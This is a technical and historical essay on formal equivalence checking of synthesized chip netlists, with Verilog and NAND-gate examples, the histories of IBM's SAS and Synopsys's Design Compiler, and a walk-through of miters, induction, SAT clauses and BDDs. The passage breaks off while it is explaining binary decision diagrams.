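# Formal equivalence checking and the cost of trusting automated logic synthesis

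## From a hardware description to gates

Formal equivalence checking is a method in chip design for proving that two descriptions of a digital circuit behave the same for every allowed input. Engineers mostly use it to compare the description they wrote with the network of logic gates that a program called a logic synthesis tool derived from it. *Logic Synthesis in a Nutshell* (Jiang and Devadas, 2008) describes synthesis as a highly automated search for the gate-level version of a design that best meets the designer's constraints. A single chip could already hold several billion transistors at that time, so nobody could check the tool's work by reading it. AI systems now also produce more code, proofs and research results than people can read, and only some of that output comes with an exact reference to check it against.

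### One circuit, written twice

Chip designers work at the register-transfer level (RTL). They decide which values the chip stores and write the logic that computes the next value of each one, in a language such as VHDL or Verilog. Lööw (2025), in *The Simulation Semantics of Synthesisable Verilog*, calls Verilog the most popular of these languages.

A selector makes a good first example. It has three one-bit inputs, a, b and s, and one output, y. When s is 1 the output copies a, and otherwise it copies b. In Verilog this takes one line, which reads "if s then a, else b":

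```
assign y = s ? a : b;
```

A gate is a small circuit that computes one simple function of its input bits. The NAND gate outputs 0 when both of its inputs are 1, and outputs 1 in every other case. NAND gates alone are enough to build any logical function, and the selector needs four of them:

```
nand g1 (n1, s, s);
nand g2 (n2, a, s);
nand g3 (n3, b, n1);
nand g4 (y, n2, n3);
```

This second form is a netlist, a list of gates and the wires that join them. Each line gives a gate's name, its output wire and its two inputs, in that order. Gate g1 inverts s. Gate g2 outputs the inverse of a when s is 1, g3 outputs the inverse of b when s is 0, and g4 combines the two and undoes the inversion. The two forms give the same output for all eight combinations of a, b and s, which is the kind of fact an equivalence checker proves.

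The selector has no memory, and engineers call such logic combinational. Memory comes from registers. A register consists of flip-flops, each of which stores one bit. It takes in a new value at every tick of the clock, a signal that switches steadily between 0 and 1, and holds that value until the next tick. Here is the selector again with a register q behind it, and with the register's own output in the place of b:

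```
always @(posedge clk) q <= s ? a : q;
```

The words "posedge clk" mean the moment when the clock rises. If s is 1 at that moment, the register stores a; if s is 0, it keeps its current value. As Lööw explains, the arrow delays the new value until every other part of the design has read the old one, which imitates real registers.

Registers also divide a large design into pieces called logic cones. A register's logic cone consists of the gates found by tracing the wires backwards from its input until each path reaches a register's output or an input of the chip. The cone of q contains the four NAND gates and ends at s, a and q itself. Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026), in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, define cones this way for both registers and chip outputs, and note that cones may overlap because one gate can feed several registers.

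### The steps of synthesis

*RTL Synthesis* (2024), a lecture from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, shows how a commercial synthesis tool handles a circuit even smaller than the selector. The circuit has two inputs and outputs 1 when they differ. The lecturer writes it in a roundabout way as "a and not b, or b and not a".

The tool first reads the Verilog and elaborates it, turning the text into a graph of operations and their dependencies. An addition in the source is still an addition in this graph. Next the tool replaces the operations with generic gates, which are not tied to any manufacturer's process. It then maps the generic gates to standard cells, the ready-made gates in a library for one manufacturing process, and makes a last round of improvements. For this example the final netlist is one cell, an XOR gate.

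The tool simplifies the logic throughout most of this process. It can do so because, as Jiang and Devadas put it, different formulas can represent the same function, and the tool may pick whichever uses the fewest resources. In the lecture's example, a circuit that computes a + b × c on two-bit numbers needs a multiplier and an adder. If c is fixed at 2, the tool carries the constant through the logic until no recognizable multiplier is left, only two small adder cells.

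YosysHQ's *Mapping to cell libraries*, part of the manual for the open-source synthesis tool Yosys, illustrates the mapping step with a two-bit counter and a library of five cells: a buffer (area 6), a NOT gate (3), a NAND gate (4), a NOR gate (4) and a flip-flop (18). Yosys's own generic gates include a selector, but this library has none, so the tool must build every selector from the library's cells. The four NAND gates above would take up 16 units of area, but gate g1 only inverts s, so replacing it with a NOT gate reduces the total area to 15. Synthesis tools make substitutions like this throughout a design.

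The designer sets limits on area, speed and power. The WPI lecturer asks for a clock of 100 MHz, which leaves 10,000 picoseconds between ticks. The XOR cell needs 156 picoseconds, so the slack is 9,844 picoseconds. A design with negative slack is too slow for the requested clock. Feng and Abraham (2021), in *Formal Equivalence Checking*, lectures given at the University of Texas at Austin, describe how synthesis saves power by adding clock gates that are not in the designer's RTL, which stop the clock to idle flip-flops.

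These goals conflict, and the result depends on the network the tool starts from. *Mixed Structural Choice Operator* (2025) distinguishes mapping for delay, which shortens the longest path through the cells, from mapping for area, and notes that two networks with the same function but different structure can produce very different netlists. *RTLREX* (2026), which tests a system that recovers RTL from netlists, gives an idea of the size of this effect. It mapped each original netlist and its recovered version with the same cell library and the same limits. Over 29 circuits, the recovered versions were on average only about 1.2% smaller and 1.2% faster, but one was 41.6% smaller, and another was 18.7% faster and 12.2% larger.

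### Why the gates are hard to recognize

According to *HWRE-Bench* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), synthesis discards names, hierarchy (the division of a design into modules), word-level structure (the fact that eight wires together carry one number) and the parameters from which a designer generated a block. In an example from Efe and colleagues, a counter written as "counter + 1" becomes a chain of XOR and AND gates. The cells have names like OAI2BB1X1, and the WPI lecturer advises students to look up what such a cell does in the library's documentation.

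Recent AI models rarely succeeded when Efe and colleagues gave them whole netlists and asked for readable RTL. A reply counted as a success if a formal tool proved it equivalent to the netlist and it had over 60% fewer logical operators. Of 152 replies to the standard prompt, 7 succeeded. All 22 attempts on one controller of only 111 gates failed. The researchers had removed every name, including those of the chip's inputs and outputs, so the task was harder than the one an engineer faces with a netlist from their own project. Cutting the netlists into arbitrary smaller pieces did not help, so size was not the only problem. When the researchers instead cut them into cones that held all the next-state logic for a group of related registers, and had models rewrite and reassemble the pieces under a formal checker, 88 of 119 runs succeeded.

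To an engineer, a wrong netlist therefore looks much like a right one. Swapping wires a and b in the four-gate selector leaves its gates, area and number of connections unchanged. The output is still correct for half of the eight possible inputs, those in which a and b are equal.

### How a netlist stops matching its RTL

Jiang and Villa (2009), in *Hardware Equivalence and Property Verification*, accept that in theory every synthesis step is correct by construction and so preserves the circuit's function. But they argue that relying on this would require verifying the synthesis tools themselves, a process that would never end. They recommend comparing the output of each step with its input instead. Mismatches have four main sources.

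**Bugs in the synthesis tool.** Synthesis tools are large programs, and researchers have documented faults even in widely used ones.

**Different readings of the language.** The netlist can also differ from what the designer simulated when no tool has a bug. Designers test their RTL in a simulator, a program that runs the description on sample inputs, and the simulator and the synthesizer do not always take the same text to mean the same circuit. Here is the selector with a common slip:

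```
always @(s or a) y = s ? a : b;
```

The simulator updates y only when a signal listed after the @ sign changes. Because b is missing from the list, y keeps its old value in simulation when only b changes. A synthesizer typically ignores the omission and builds an ordinary selector. Accellera's *Functional Mismatches* (2002), a draft annex from a standards group, documents the same mistake for an AND gate, along with about a dozen other pitfalls. A 25-nanosecond delay written into the RTL appears in the simulation but not in the gates. If a signal is assigned the value x, the simulator treats it as "unknown", while the synthesizer treats it as "any value will do" and picks whichever value makes the logic smallest.

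According to Lööw, the Verilog language standard defines how the language behaves in simulation but not which constructs a synthesizer should accept. A separate synthesis standard once existed, but its publishers withdrew it and nothing has replaced it. Lööw describes what remains as "relatively well-understood folklore".

Even simulators can produce different results from the same Verilog code. Some code leaves the order of events open, so two simulators can differ while both following the standard. Other differences come from simulator bugs. Zheng, Qu and Lyu (2026), in *GI-RTL-Fuzz*, had a language model write unusual Verilog, ran it through three simulators and reported 15 new bugs and inconsistencies. In one case, a simulator accepted an illegal expression that the other two rejected.

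An equivalence checker must also interpret the RTL. If its interpretation matches the synthesizer's, the faulty line above passes the check, even though the designer's simulations exercised a different circuit. A paper from Arm on the value x recommends changing equivalence checkers' default settings because they also leave some bugs hidden.

Errors can arise between tools. After synthesis, other programs modify the netlist before it goes to the factory. They position the cells, swap some for stronger versions and add scan chains, extra wiring that lets test equipment reach the flip-flops in a finished chip. Each program depends on files written by another, and some of the relevant facts are not in the RTL. Feng and Abraham discuss constraints, which tell the tool, for instance, that a signal will always be 1. If a constraint says that s is always 1, the synthesizer reduces the selector to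 a wire from a to y. This is a good optimization if s never changes on that chip. But if the constraint came from a different product or an old version of the control file, synthesis has removed a selector the chip needs.

**Late edits by hand.** When someone finds a mistake shortly before manufacture, rerunning the whole flow could disturb a layout that already meets its timing. Engineers therefore often change a few gates directly in the netlist, which is called an engineering change order. Zhou and colleagues count one variety, in which only the metal wiring changes, among the routine jobs of hardware engineering. Engineers make these edits in the nameless text described above, usually under time pressure, and can easily swap two wires by mistake.

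### Two separate questions

A chip can be wrong for two reasons, which Jiang and Villa separate by the question an engineer would ask. The first question is "is what I designed what I wanted?" The second is whether the result of one design stage is the same as the result of the stage before.

Suppose the customer wanted b when s is 1, but the designer misread the request and wrote the selector shown here. A synthesis tool correctly translates that line into four gates. An equivalence checker compares the gates with the line, finds no input on which they differ, and reports a pass, even though the chip does not do what the customer wanted.

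Equivalence checking answers only the second question. It needs a reference description that everyone has agreed to treat as correct. In chip design this is the RTL, which engineers call the "golden" model. Engineers check the RTL itself through simulation, human review and property checking, in which they write down requirements (for example, that two crossing roads never both get a green light) and a tool tries to prove that the design meets them. These methods depend on somebody thinking of the right test or requirement. Equivalence checking does not, because the RTL already specifies what the gates must do for every input the designer allows. For the same reason, it lets any mistake in the RTL through to the finished chip.

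## How chip designers came to accept synthesized netlists

IBM wrote its own tools in the 1970s and used them on its own mainframes. Its history partly fits the common account, in which engineers distrusted synthesized gates and accepted them only once an equivalence checker could prove them correct. Companies that bought their synthesis tools, from the late 1980s on, have a different history. If the common account were true of them too, chip design would be a clear precedent for proving other automated work correct before relying on it.

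### A check for gates that people had drawn

In the late 1970s IBM was designing the 3081, a mainframe much larger than its predecessors. *Design Automation in IBM* (Case, Correia and colleagues, September 1981), a history in the company's own journal, gives 460,000 logic circuits for a typical large processor of that generation, against 90,000 for the earlier 3033. (A "circuit" at IBM was roughly what other companies called a gate.) Engineers had often tested new designs by building prototypes from older, less dense parts. This became very hard with hundreds of circuits on a chip, so the 3081 team turned to simulation. The team found 84% of the machine's logic design problems this way before any hardware existed, according to *EDA in IBM* (Darringer, Davidson and colleagues, 2000), a later company history of electronic design automation (EDA), the industry's name for chip design software.

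The designers first drew flow charts of the machine's behavior, showing what to compute and where to store the result when a register held a given value and a given signal arrived. Today's engineers would call this RTL. The designers then worked out by hand which gates to connect and recorded the gates in a second language. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John Darringer* (2010), Darringer, who led IBM's later work on synthesis, remembers designers complaining that they had to design everything twice.

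The flow charts were worth the effort because IBM could simulate them early and quickly. The 3081 followed strict clocking rules, so a separate program could check the timing of every path, and the functional simulator only had to work out what each register held at the end of a clock cycle. Darringer and colleagues reported that this made it 10 to 100 times faster than older simulators. But the factory built the machine from a separate description of the gates, and if a designer connected the wrong two wires there, simulating the flow charts would not reveal the mistake.

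IBM's Static Analysis System, or SAS, filled that gap. In the general method that Case and colleagues describe, one program translated the flow charts into a network of AND, OR and NAND gates without tailoring it to any particular technology. IBM called this network "pseudologic" and took it as correct. A second program compared it with the designer's gates, and either established that the two computed the same functions or produced input values for which they differed. Case and colleagues credit R. Bahnsen, H. Halliwell and G. Smith with different parts of this work, and the three published their paper on SAS in 1982. SAS split a function into the case where one input is 0 and the case where it is 1, and its users could choose where to cut a large circuit into smaller pieces. Darringer and colleagues write that SAS removed the need to verify function at the gate level on the 3081 and later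 on the ES/9000 mainframes.

Case and colleagues write that IBM compared the pseudologic with "the manually implemented design". SAS began as a way to catch human mistakes. However, the translation from flow charts to pseudologic was itself a crude kind of synthesis, so IBM already trusted a program to turn behavior into gates, provided those gates would not be manufactured.

In the 1990s, IBM again needed a new checker for human work, because its fastest processors now used circuits that engineers designed transistor by transistor. Verity, which dates from 1994, worked out the logical function of a transistor network and compared it with the RTL. It also handled assumptions that designers of these circuits often made, such as that two inputs would never both be 1. Verity used the assumption when it checked the block that relied on it, and then had to prove it for the block that supplied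 those inputs.

### Synthesis comes to IBM

Darringer began exploring synthesis around 1978, before it was an official project. By his account, the idea grew out of the methods used on the 3081. IBM had chips with both a formal description of their behavior and a gate network that SAS had shown to match it, and he wondered why a program could not produce the network from the description. Experienced managers told him that people had tried and that it could not be done. Existing programs reduced logic to two layers of gates, but paths in IBM's circuits were often 20 or 30 gates deep, and flattening them made the circuits vastly larger. Darringer's group stopped looking for the best possible circuit and instead applied many small rewrites that each preserved the circuit's function.

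In Darringer's account, IBM tried its synthesis program on three chips. For one of them, the program used one circuit fewer than the human design, and the chip's designer did not believe it. The designer went through all 20 or 25 pages of logic diagrams, complained that the machine-generated names and layout were unreadable, and eventually agreed. IBM had a tool that could prove the two designs equivalent, but the designer was convinced by reading the diagrams.

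In *Logic Synthesis Through Local Transformations* (1981), Joyner, Berman and colleagues still called the system experimental. They argued that design changes had become so expensive that a correct chip now mattered more than one with the fewest circuits, which suited a program that was reliable but not especially good at minimizing circuits. The program got its chance when a manager who had to deliver a module of 100 chips, with a late start and too few designers, decided to gamble on synthesis. After a lot of work, the program produced 96 of the 100 chips without manual design. Meanwhile, engineers at Poughkeepsie, where IBM designed its mainframes, would ask Darringer why his program was generating "this junk".

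In the interview, Darringer places this project between 1981 and 1983. The written history by Darringer and colleagues dates the first production use of IBM's Logic Synthesis System to 1982. The two accounts match less closely on the machine. The history links the system to chips for the ES/9000, while Darringer describes in the interview a module that handled a mainframe's connections to disks and other devices. He thinks every IBM chip went through the program by about 1986 or 1987.

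The equivalence check came before the synthesizer, by a few years at most. The written history also lists SAS under 1982, which would date the check and the synthesizer to the same year. But the same history includes the equivalence proof in the 3081's method, Darringer recalls its use in the late 1970s, and Case and colleagues described the technique in print in September 1981.

The checker helped synthesis indirectly. It gave designers a reason to keep an exact, machine-readable description of behavior, which a synthesizer needs as its input. They could also check a synthesized chip with the same procedure they used for a hand-drawn one. Darringer remembers objections about feasibility, circuit count, readable diagrams and schedules, but he does not describe anyone at IBM refusing to accept synthesized logic without a proof. Darringer and colleagues add that a trivial change to the source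 could produce a completely different netlist, which was a nuisance for everyone who had already tuned the old one. Since IBM's engineers had a checker throughout, we cannot tell from their experience what they would have done without one.

### How Synopsys won its customers

Synopsys, the maker of Design Compiler, grew out of a General Electric research group that faced layoffs when GE left the semiconductor business. Synopsys founder Aart de Geus raised about $4.7 million by September 1987 and moved the company to California. Its early customers were computer makers that designed application-specific chips for their own products and had semiconductor companies manufacture them.

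In an oral history from the Computer History Museum (2013), de Geus describes a visit to the computer maker Sun Microsystems in late 1987 or early 1988. Sun's engineers handed over a circuit they had already designed, and within minutes the Synopsys program returned a version 30% smaller and 30% faster. The first reaction was that it had to be wrong, since somebody had worked hard on that circuit for weeks or months. The engineers took the result away to check it and reported two or three weeks later that it worked, though de Geus does not say how they checked.

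Harvey Jones, the company's first chief executive, made this kind of trial into a sales method. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Harvey Jones* (2009), he explains that Synopsys at first played down compiling a chip from a high-level language and offered instead to improve circuits that customers already had. An engineer could run the tool alongside the normal schedule and lose nothing if the new circuit was no better. Once engineers trusted the optimizer, Jones says, putting a compiler on top of it was "a very short jump".

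Synopsys wanted a language that already had a strong simulator, so it approached Gateway Design Automation, the owner of Verilog. According to Jones, Gateway's product was by then the standard simulator for gate-level designs. The two companies' salespeople began calling on the same customers, one after the other. A typical buyer of synthesis therefore had a simulator to check the resulting gates, or had recently heard a sales pitch for one.

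Jones and de Geus were talking about their own company some twenty years afterwards, and had no doubt forgotten some of the awkward trials. Still, neither of them mentions using a proof of equivalence to win customers. Synopsys later sold an equivalence checker, so they had good reason to mention such a proof if it had mattered. Jones also claims that 80% of the world's chips went through Synopsys tools when the company began to expand beyond synthesis. He gives no year, but it was probably in the first half of the 1990s, since he says his time as chief executive was winding down around 1993.

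### What engineers checked, and what they complained about

The main safeguard was gate-level simulation. Engineers ran their tests on the netlist and compared the results with what they expected, which exposed faults. *SATYA* (1989) describes a Bell Labs system that used simulation to compare synthesized logic with its source program, written in a subset of C. The system found errors in both the synthesizer and users' descriptions.

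Users of Design Compiler traded similar experiences on ESNUG, a mailing list run by an engineer named John Cooley and archived on the website DeepChip. In one early exchange, a gate-level simulation had returned X, Verilog's "unknown" value. Michael Chen of Vertex Semiconductor suggested that this happened because the source code assigned the same signal in two separate processes, which left two gates driving one wire after synthesis.

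Cooley (1994) circulated a worse case in a January issue. David Sherman of Cirrus Logic had written an eight-bit counter with a load signal, which should copy eight bits of data into the counter at once. Each flip-flop had a set pin, which forces it to 1, and a reset pin, which forces it to 0. The load signal should therefore reach the set pin only when the data bit is 1, and the reset pin only when it is 0. Design Compiler wired the load signal straight to the set pin, so whenever a data bit was 0, its flip-flop received the set and reset signals at the same time. Synopsys had promised in its manuals that this code would work. Sherman confirmed the same fault in VHDL and passed on the tedious workaround of spelling out each bit's behavior separately.

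People also read the output. In the same issue, an engineer at the chip company IDT complained that the tool overused NOR gates, often combining them with inverters where plain NAND gates would have been smaller and faster. In another exchange on DeepChip, Paul Zimmer of Hewlett-Packard objected that the tool deleted flip-flops without warning. He conceded that the result in his example was "correct", because it did what the simulator did, but he still wanted a warning because a designer almost never intends this.

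Designers also complained that synthesis was slow. Neil Barrett of SynOptics reported on DeepChip that a design of 3,000 to 4,000 gates had taken more than 36 hours to synthesize because it contained a 192-bit register. After he split the register into 24-bit pieces, synthesis took about 16 minutes.

An equivalence checker would have helped little with most of these problems. It would have passed the surplus NOR gates and, presumably, the missing flip-flops, and it would not have made anything faster. Sherman's counter is the clear exception, because the tool produced wrong logic from code that the manual allowed. Even then, the response was to publish a workaround and carry on. Letters to a mailing list are a skewed sample, since anyone who had given up on synthesis was unlikely to write in. But these letters came from engineers at several well-known companies who had encountered serious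 faults and kept using the tool.

The chip's manufacturer, whose engineers turned the customer's netlist into a physical layout, had the last chance to catch errors. Electronic Design's *The ASIC Vendor's View Of RTL Rule Checking*, from a somewhat later period, describes the netlists that manufacturers of ASICs (application-specific chips) received as frequently "riddled with problems". Dan Deisz of the manufacturer LSI Logic traced many of these problems back to the RTL and said synthesis had made them worse. The problems he mentions are slow paths and overcrowded wiring, though. If a netlist was tidy and fast enough but computed the wrong function, a manufacturer could notice only by comparing it with something else from the customer, such as the RTL or expected test results.

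### Chrysalis, Formality and Verplex

By the end of the 1990s, a market for equivalence checkers had formed around three products. Chrysalis Symbolic Design, a small company in Massachusetts, sold Design VERIFYer. Synopsys launched Formality in February 1998. Verplex Systems, a start-up in California, sold the tool that later became Cadence's Conformal.

Tech Monitor reported the sale of Chrysalis to the design software company Avant!, in 1999 judging by the other deals in the article. It put Chrysalis's market share at 64%, citing the research firm Dataquest, and said the company had about 100 customers, including AMD, Ericsson, Fujitsu, Hewlett-Packard, LSI Logic, Sun and Texas Instruments. IBM was also a customer, even though it had Verity. The business was still precarious. Chrysalis's closest competitor, Abstract, had failed the year before despite funding from Intel.

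The lead did not last. Dataquest figures reproduced in DeepChip (2003) put fiscal 2000 sales at $14.0 million for Formality (44%), $10.5 million for Verplex (33%) and $4.1 million for Chrysalis (13%). Cooley also counted letters from users. In 2001, 82% of them favored Verplex over Formality. A year later the split was 54 to 46, and in 2003 14 letters favored Formality, 6 favored Verplex and 6 called the tools equal. The sales figures are the better guide to which tools people were using, since Formality already led in revenue when four letters in five preferred Verplex. *Golson's Comparison Of Formality vs. Chrysalis Design VERIFYer* (2002) recounts that the Chrysalis tool had passed from Avant! to Synopsys by October 2002. Synopsys, the leading seller of synthesis tools, now owned two of the three main checkers.

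Customers bought these tools mainly because gate-level simulation could not keep up with larger designs. Verplex argued in ISD Magazine (2001) that simulation started to become impractical at around 250,000 gates. Verplex had a commercial interest in this claim, but Fujitsu, a chip manufacturer, gave much the same reason for writing its own checker. *Logic Equivalence Verification System* (1999), an article in Fujitsu's technical journal, reports that simulation was taking longer and longer while covering less and less of each design. It adds that, by common estimate, logic verification now took half of all design effort.

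The other reason was that engineers had to verify the netlist again after late hand edits, as an article on the industry site Design & Reuse points out. Golson, a consultant, had spent about a year using formal tools to do this after extensive changes to a netlist of several million gates. In this role, the commercial checkers did the job for which IBM had built SAS, catching mistakes that people made in gates.

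### When most designers first had a checker

Jim Hogan, a veteran investor in chip design software, gives an account close to the common one in *Jim Hogan on how "this is not your father's formal verification"* (Hogan, 2016). He says that when Design Compiler arrived, everyone started asking how to know that its gates matched the Verilog, and that most chip designers got their answer in 1999 with Verplex. Elsewhere in the piece, he dates the commercial success of equivalence checking from the founding of Verplex in 1997.

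The customer counts do not fit this account well. Verplex told ISD Magazine that it had seven customers in the first half of 1999. Chrysalis had about 100 at roughly the same time, yet Hogan's history omits Chrysalis. When he wrote it, Hogan was on the board of OneSpin, a smaller maker of equivalence checkers, so he had an interest in the subject but no obvious reason to favor Verplex over Chrysalis.

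Hogan is probably wrong about which equivalence checker came first, but his date may still be about right for when most engineers first encountered one. A company counts as a customer even if only one specialist there uses the tool on one project, so 100 customers in 1999 could mean that rather few designers had used a checker themselves. Verplex grew from 7 customers to 150 by March 2001, as one would expect if checkers were spreading from specialists to other engineers. Hogan's date falls about ten years after Sun's engineers took their smaller circuit home to check it. In his own telling, designers were already using Design Compiler when they began to worry about its output.

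Hogan also remembers that the checkers did not reassure designers at first. Many saw formal verification as a black art, and a message from such a tool that the chip was fine "didn't help at all". They now had to decide whether to trust the checker as well as the synthesizer. He says they came round because the checkers worked. Synopsys had won acceptance for its optimizer in much the same way, by letting engineers try it on circuits they knew.

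A dispute from 2007 suggests how far attitudes had moved. About 40 flip-flops had vanished from an anonymous user's netlist, the same kind of surprise that had annoyed Zimmer in the 1990s. This time the user ran the equivalence checker Conformal, concluded from its results that the flip-flops should have stayed, and blamed a bug in the synthesis tool. *Questioning the 40 missing DFFs Verplex "found"*, a reply by another anonymous engineer, The Silver Surfer (2007), questioned that conclusion, but the first user had relied on the checker to judge the synthesis tool.

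### Using the gates and giving up the tests

Engineers made two decisions at different times, which the common account treats as one. They decided to use synthesized gates, and they decided to stop testing the function of those gates by simulation and rely on tests of the RTL instead.

Buyers of Design Compiler accepted synthesized netlists without a formal proof from about 1988 onwards. They relied on simulation, their own reading of the netlist and trials like Sun's, and they put up with known bugs because the gain in speed and area was large. The claim that designers accepted synthesis only once equivalence checking was available is therefore wrong by roughly a decade for these buyers. The claimed order is correct at IBM, where an equivalence check existed before synthesis entered production. But it is unproven that acceptance there depended on the check, because IBM had built it for other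 reasons and nobody seems to have made it a condition.

The claim is much stronger for the second decision. IBM stopped functional verification at the gate level once it had SAS, and those gates had been designed by hand. Other companies began to do the same in the late 1990s, when their chips had become too large for gate-level simulation and they could buy equivalence checkers. A team could simulate 20,000 gates and accept some doubt. When a design had several million gates and engineers were still editing the netlist by hand in the last weeks, simulation could no longer cover enough of it, and a proof of equivalence was the practical way to keep relying on the RTL.

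## How an equivalence check proves two circuits the same

A chip takes in new inputs at every tick of its clock and may run for years, so nobody can compare two designs on every sequence of inputs. The standard equivalence check, called a combinational check, avoids sequences by pairing each register in one design with a register in the other and comparing only the logic between registers.

### Reading the designs and pairing their registers

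The checker first turns both designs into networks of simple gates. For the netlist, it looks up what each cell does in descriptions supplied with the cell library. Feng and Abraham point out that the library's developers vouch for these descriptions, so the check assumes they are correct. For the RTL, the checker needs a small synthesizer of its own. Kunz's lecture slides from the University of Kaiserslautern, *State-of-the-Art in Equivalence Checking*, describe a procedure that produces unoptimized gates, much like the pseudologic IBM generated from its flow charts.

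Next, the checker looks for corresponding registers in the two circuits. Synthesis discards most internal names but usually keeps register names recognizable, so the checker can match many pairs by name. An engineer can specify others by hand, and the checker can look for the rest by comparing how the registers behave.

Kunz works through an example with four registers in each design. All eight start in one group because any of them might correspond. The checker sets them all to the same value, simulates one clock tick and compares what the registers would store next. Registers that would store different values cannot correspond, so the checker splits the eight into a group of four and two pairs. It then repeats the test, choosing a starting value for each group. Three groups allow eight combinations of starting values, and one of these combinations splits the group of four into two more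 pairs. Each register now has exactly one possible match in the other design.

Engineers call each pair of matching registers a compare point, and they pair the chip's outputs in the same way. The checker then collects the logic cone behind each member of a pair, which is the logic that determines its value. A design with 100,000 registers becomes a little over 100,000 separate comparisons, each between two pieces of logic without any memory.

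### The miter

To compare two cones, the checker feeds the same values into both and connects their outputs to an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. The combined circuit is called a miter. The cones compute the same function if no input makes the miter output 1, and any input that does is a counterexample.

Because equivalence is defined over allowed inputs, the miter needs to be checked only on those inputs. If an engineer gives the checker the constraint that s is always 1, it ignores inputs where s is 0 and accepts the plain wire that synthesis leaves in place of the selector.

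The RTL can also leave an output open for some inputs, while the netlist has to fix a value. In an example from Feng and Abraham, the designer specifies 0 when two inputs are both 0, specifies 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and leaves the output open when both are 1. An OR gate and an XOR gate both fit this description, so each passes a check against the RTL. But a check of one gate against the other fails because their outputs differ when both inputs are 1.

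### Why comparing one clock tick is enough

The cones show only what happens between one clock tick and the next. A two-part proof by induction extends this to the whole life of the chip.

1. **The start.** At tick 0, each register holds the same value as its partner.
2. **The step.** Suppose all partners hold equal values at some tick, and both designs receive the same inputs. Both cones at every compare point then see the same values. Since the miters have shown that the cones compute the same functions, all partners also hold equal values at the next tick.

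The registers therefore agree at tick 1, so they also agree at tick 2, and so on for as long as the chip runs. The chip's outputs agree at every tick for the same reason.

For the selector with a register behind it, the step involves a single cone with inputs s, a and q. If q has the same value in both designs and the cones match, q will also be the same in both designs after the next tick, whatever s and a are.

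The proof depends on both designs starting with the same register values. Most chips have a reset signal that forces registers to known values, and the checker compares the reset logic along with everything else. A register without a reset can power up as 0 or 1. The equal start is then an assumption, and the proof covers only runs in which that register starts with the same value in both designs.

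A wrong pairing cannot produce a false pass by itself, because the pairing is a guess that the induction tests. If every miter passes and the partners start equal, they stay equal, however the checker chose the pairs. A wrong guess normally makes some miter fail, which wastes the engineer's time but does not let a bug through.

The check can also report a difference between two designs that behave identically, because it tries every combination of register values, including ones the running chip never reaches. It cannot pair registers that a tool has moved, merged or re-encoded, so those cases need other techniques.

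### Why the checker cannot simply try every input

A cone has no memory, so in principle a computer could test it on every combination of input bits. The selector's three input bits have only eight combinations, but an adder for two 64-bit numbers has 128 input bits and 2^128 combinations, about 3.4 × 10^38. Testing a trillion per second would take around 10^19 years, several hundred million times the age of the universe.

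Testing a sample of inputs can miss a fault that affects very few of them. If a netlist adds two 64-bit numbers correctly except when both consist entirely of ones, a random test has one chance in 2^128 of exposing the fault.

There is a general reason to doubt that any method can settle every miter quickly. Liu and Young (2025) note in *Simulation-based Parallel Sweeping* that the problem is co-NP-complete, which means that a fast method for all circuits would also give a fast method for a large family of other problems, in which the task is to prove that something does not exist. A counterexample is a single set of input values, which anybody can confirm by simulating both circuits once, but a proof that no counterexample exists may be enormously long.

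This describes the worst case. A checker usually compares a circuit with an optimized version of itself, and it can exploit features of such pairs.

### The selector as a list of clauses

Most current checkers use a SAT solver for at least part of the work. The solver takes a formula made of clauses, each a list of conditions joined by "or", and looks for values that make every clause true. In the version below, r is the output of the reference, "if s then a else b", and y is the output of the four NAND gates.

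```
reference:  (not s or not a or r)    (not s or a or not r)
            (s or not b or r)        (s or b or not r)
gate g1:    (s or n1)    (not s or not n1)
gate g2:    (a or n2)    (s or n2)     (not a or not s or not n2)
gate g3:    (b or n3)    (n1 or n3)    (not b or not n1 or not n3)
gate g4:    (n2 or y)    (n3 or y)     (not n2 or not n3 or not y)
miter:      (r or y)     (not r or not y)
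```

Each group of clauses describes one part of the circuit. For example, the clause "(a or n2)" means that if a is 0, n2 must be 1, because a NAND gate outputs 1 whenever one of its inputs is 0. The last line requires r and y to differ. Any values that satisfy all 17 clauses therefore describe an input on which the netlist is wrong.

The solver guesses a value for one signal and works out what follows from the clauses. Say it begins with s = 1 and a = 1. The reference clauses make r equal to 1. Gate g2 now has two inputs at 1, so n2 is 0, and this makes y equal to 1. But r and y have to differ, so the guess has failed. The other cases fail in the same way:

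| Guess | Values that follow | Clause that fails |
|---|---|---|
| s = 1, a = 1 | r = 1, n2 = 0, y = 1 | (not r or not y) |
| s = 1, a = 0 | r = 0, n1 = 0, n2 = 1, n3 = 1, y = 0 | (r or y) |
| s = 0, b = 1 | r = 1, n1 = 1, n3 = 0, y = 1 | (not r or not y) |
| s = 0, b = 0 | r = 0, n2 = 1, n3 = 1, y = 0 | (r or y) |

Four cases cover all eight input combinations, because the solver never has to assign a value to the input that s does not select. Every case ends in a contradiction, so no counterexample exists and the netlist is correct.

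Modern solvers also learn a new clause from each failure. The first failure gives the clause "(not s or not a)", which means that s and a cannot both be 1 in a counterexample. If s is 1, this clause forces a to be 0, which also fails, so the solver fixes s at 0 and never again searches the half where s is 1. In a large circuit, one learned clause can rule out a huge number of input combinations.

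Suppose an engineer editing the netlist by hand connects the second input of g3 to b instead of n1. The netlist then computes (s AND a) OR b. The clauses for g3 reduce to "(b or n3)" and "(not b or not n3)", and the other clauses don't change.

The solver again tries s = 1 and a = 1, which fails for the same reason as before. It then tries s = 1 and a = 0. The reference output r is 0, so y must be 1 for the two to differ. Because a is 0, n2 is 1. Gate g4 outputs 1 only if at least one of its inputs is 0, so n3 must be 0. The clause "(b or n3)" then requires b to be 1. This time no clause fails, and the solver reports s = 1, a = 0, b = 1. With these inputs, the reference selects a and outputs 0, while the faulty netlist outputs b, which is 1.

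This is the only one of the eight inputs that exposes the fault. The fault has a worse effect in the version with a register, where q takes the place of b. Once q is 1, the faulty logic stores 1 again at every tick, so the chip can never load a 0. The engineer knows from the counterexample exactly which situation to look at. Feng and Abraham also suggest comparing the inputs of the two cones when a check fails, since different inputs usually indicate a bigger mistake than a few wrong values do.

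### Binary decision diagrams

An older method turns each circuit into a standard form and checks whether the two forms are identical. A truth table is one such form, but a table for the 64-bit adder would need 2^128 rows. A binary decision diagram (BDD) is another, and it is often far smaller.

The diagram is a chart of questions about the inputs. For the selector, the first question is whether s is 1. If it is, the next question is whether a is 1; if not, the next question is whether b is 1. The answer to the second question is the output. IBM's SAS had already split functions in this way. A BDD adds three rules to make the result unique: the questions must come in the same order on every path, no two parts of the diagram may be identical, and no question may be included if its answer makes no difference.

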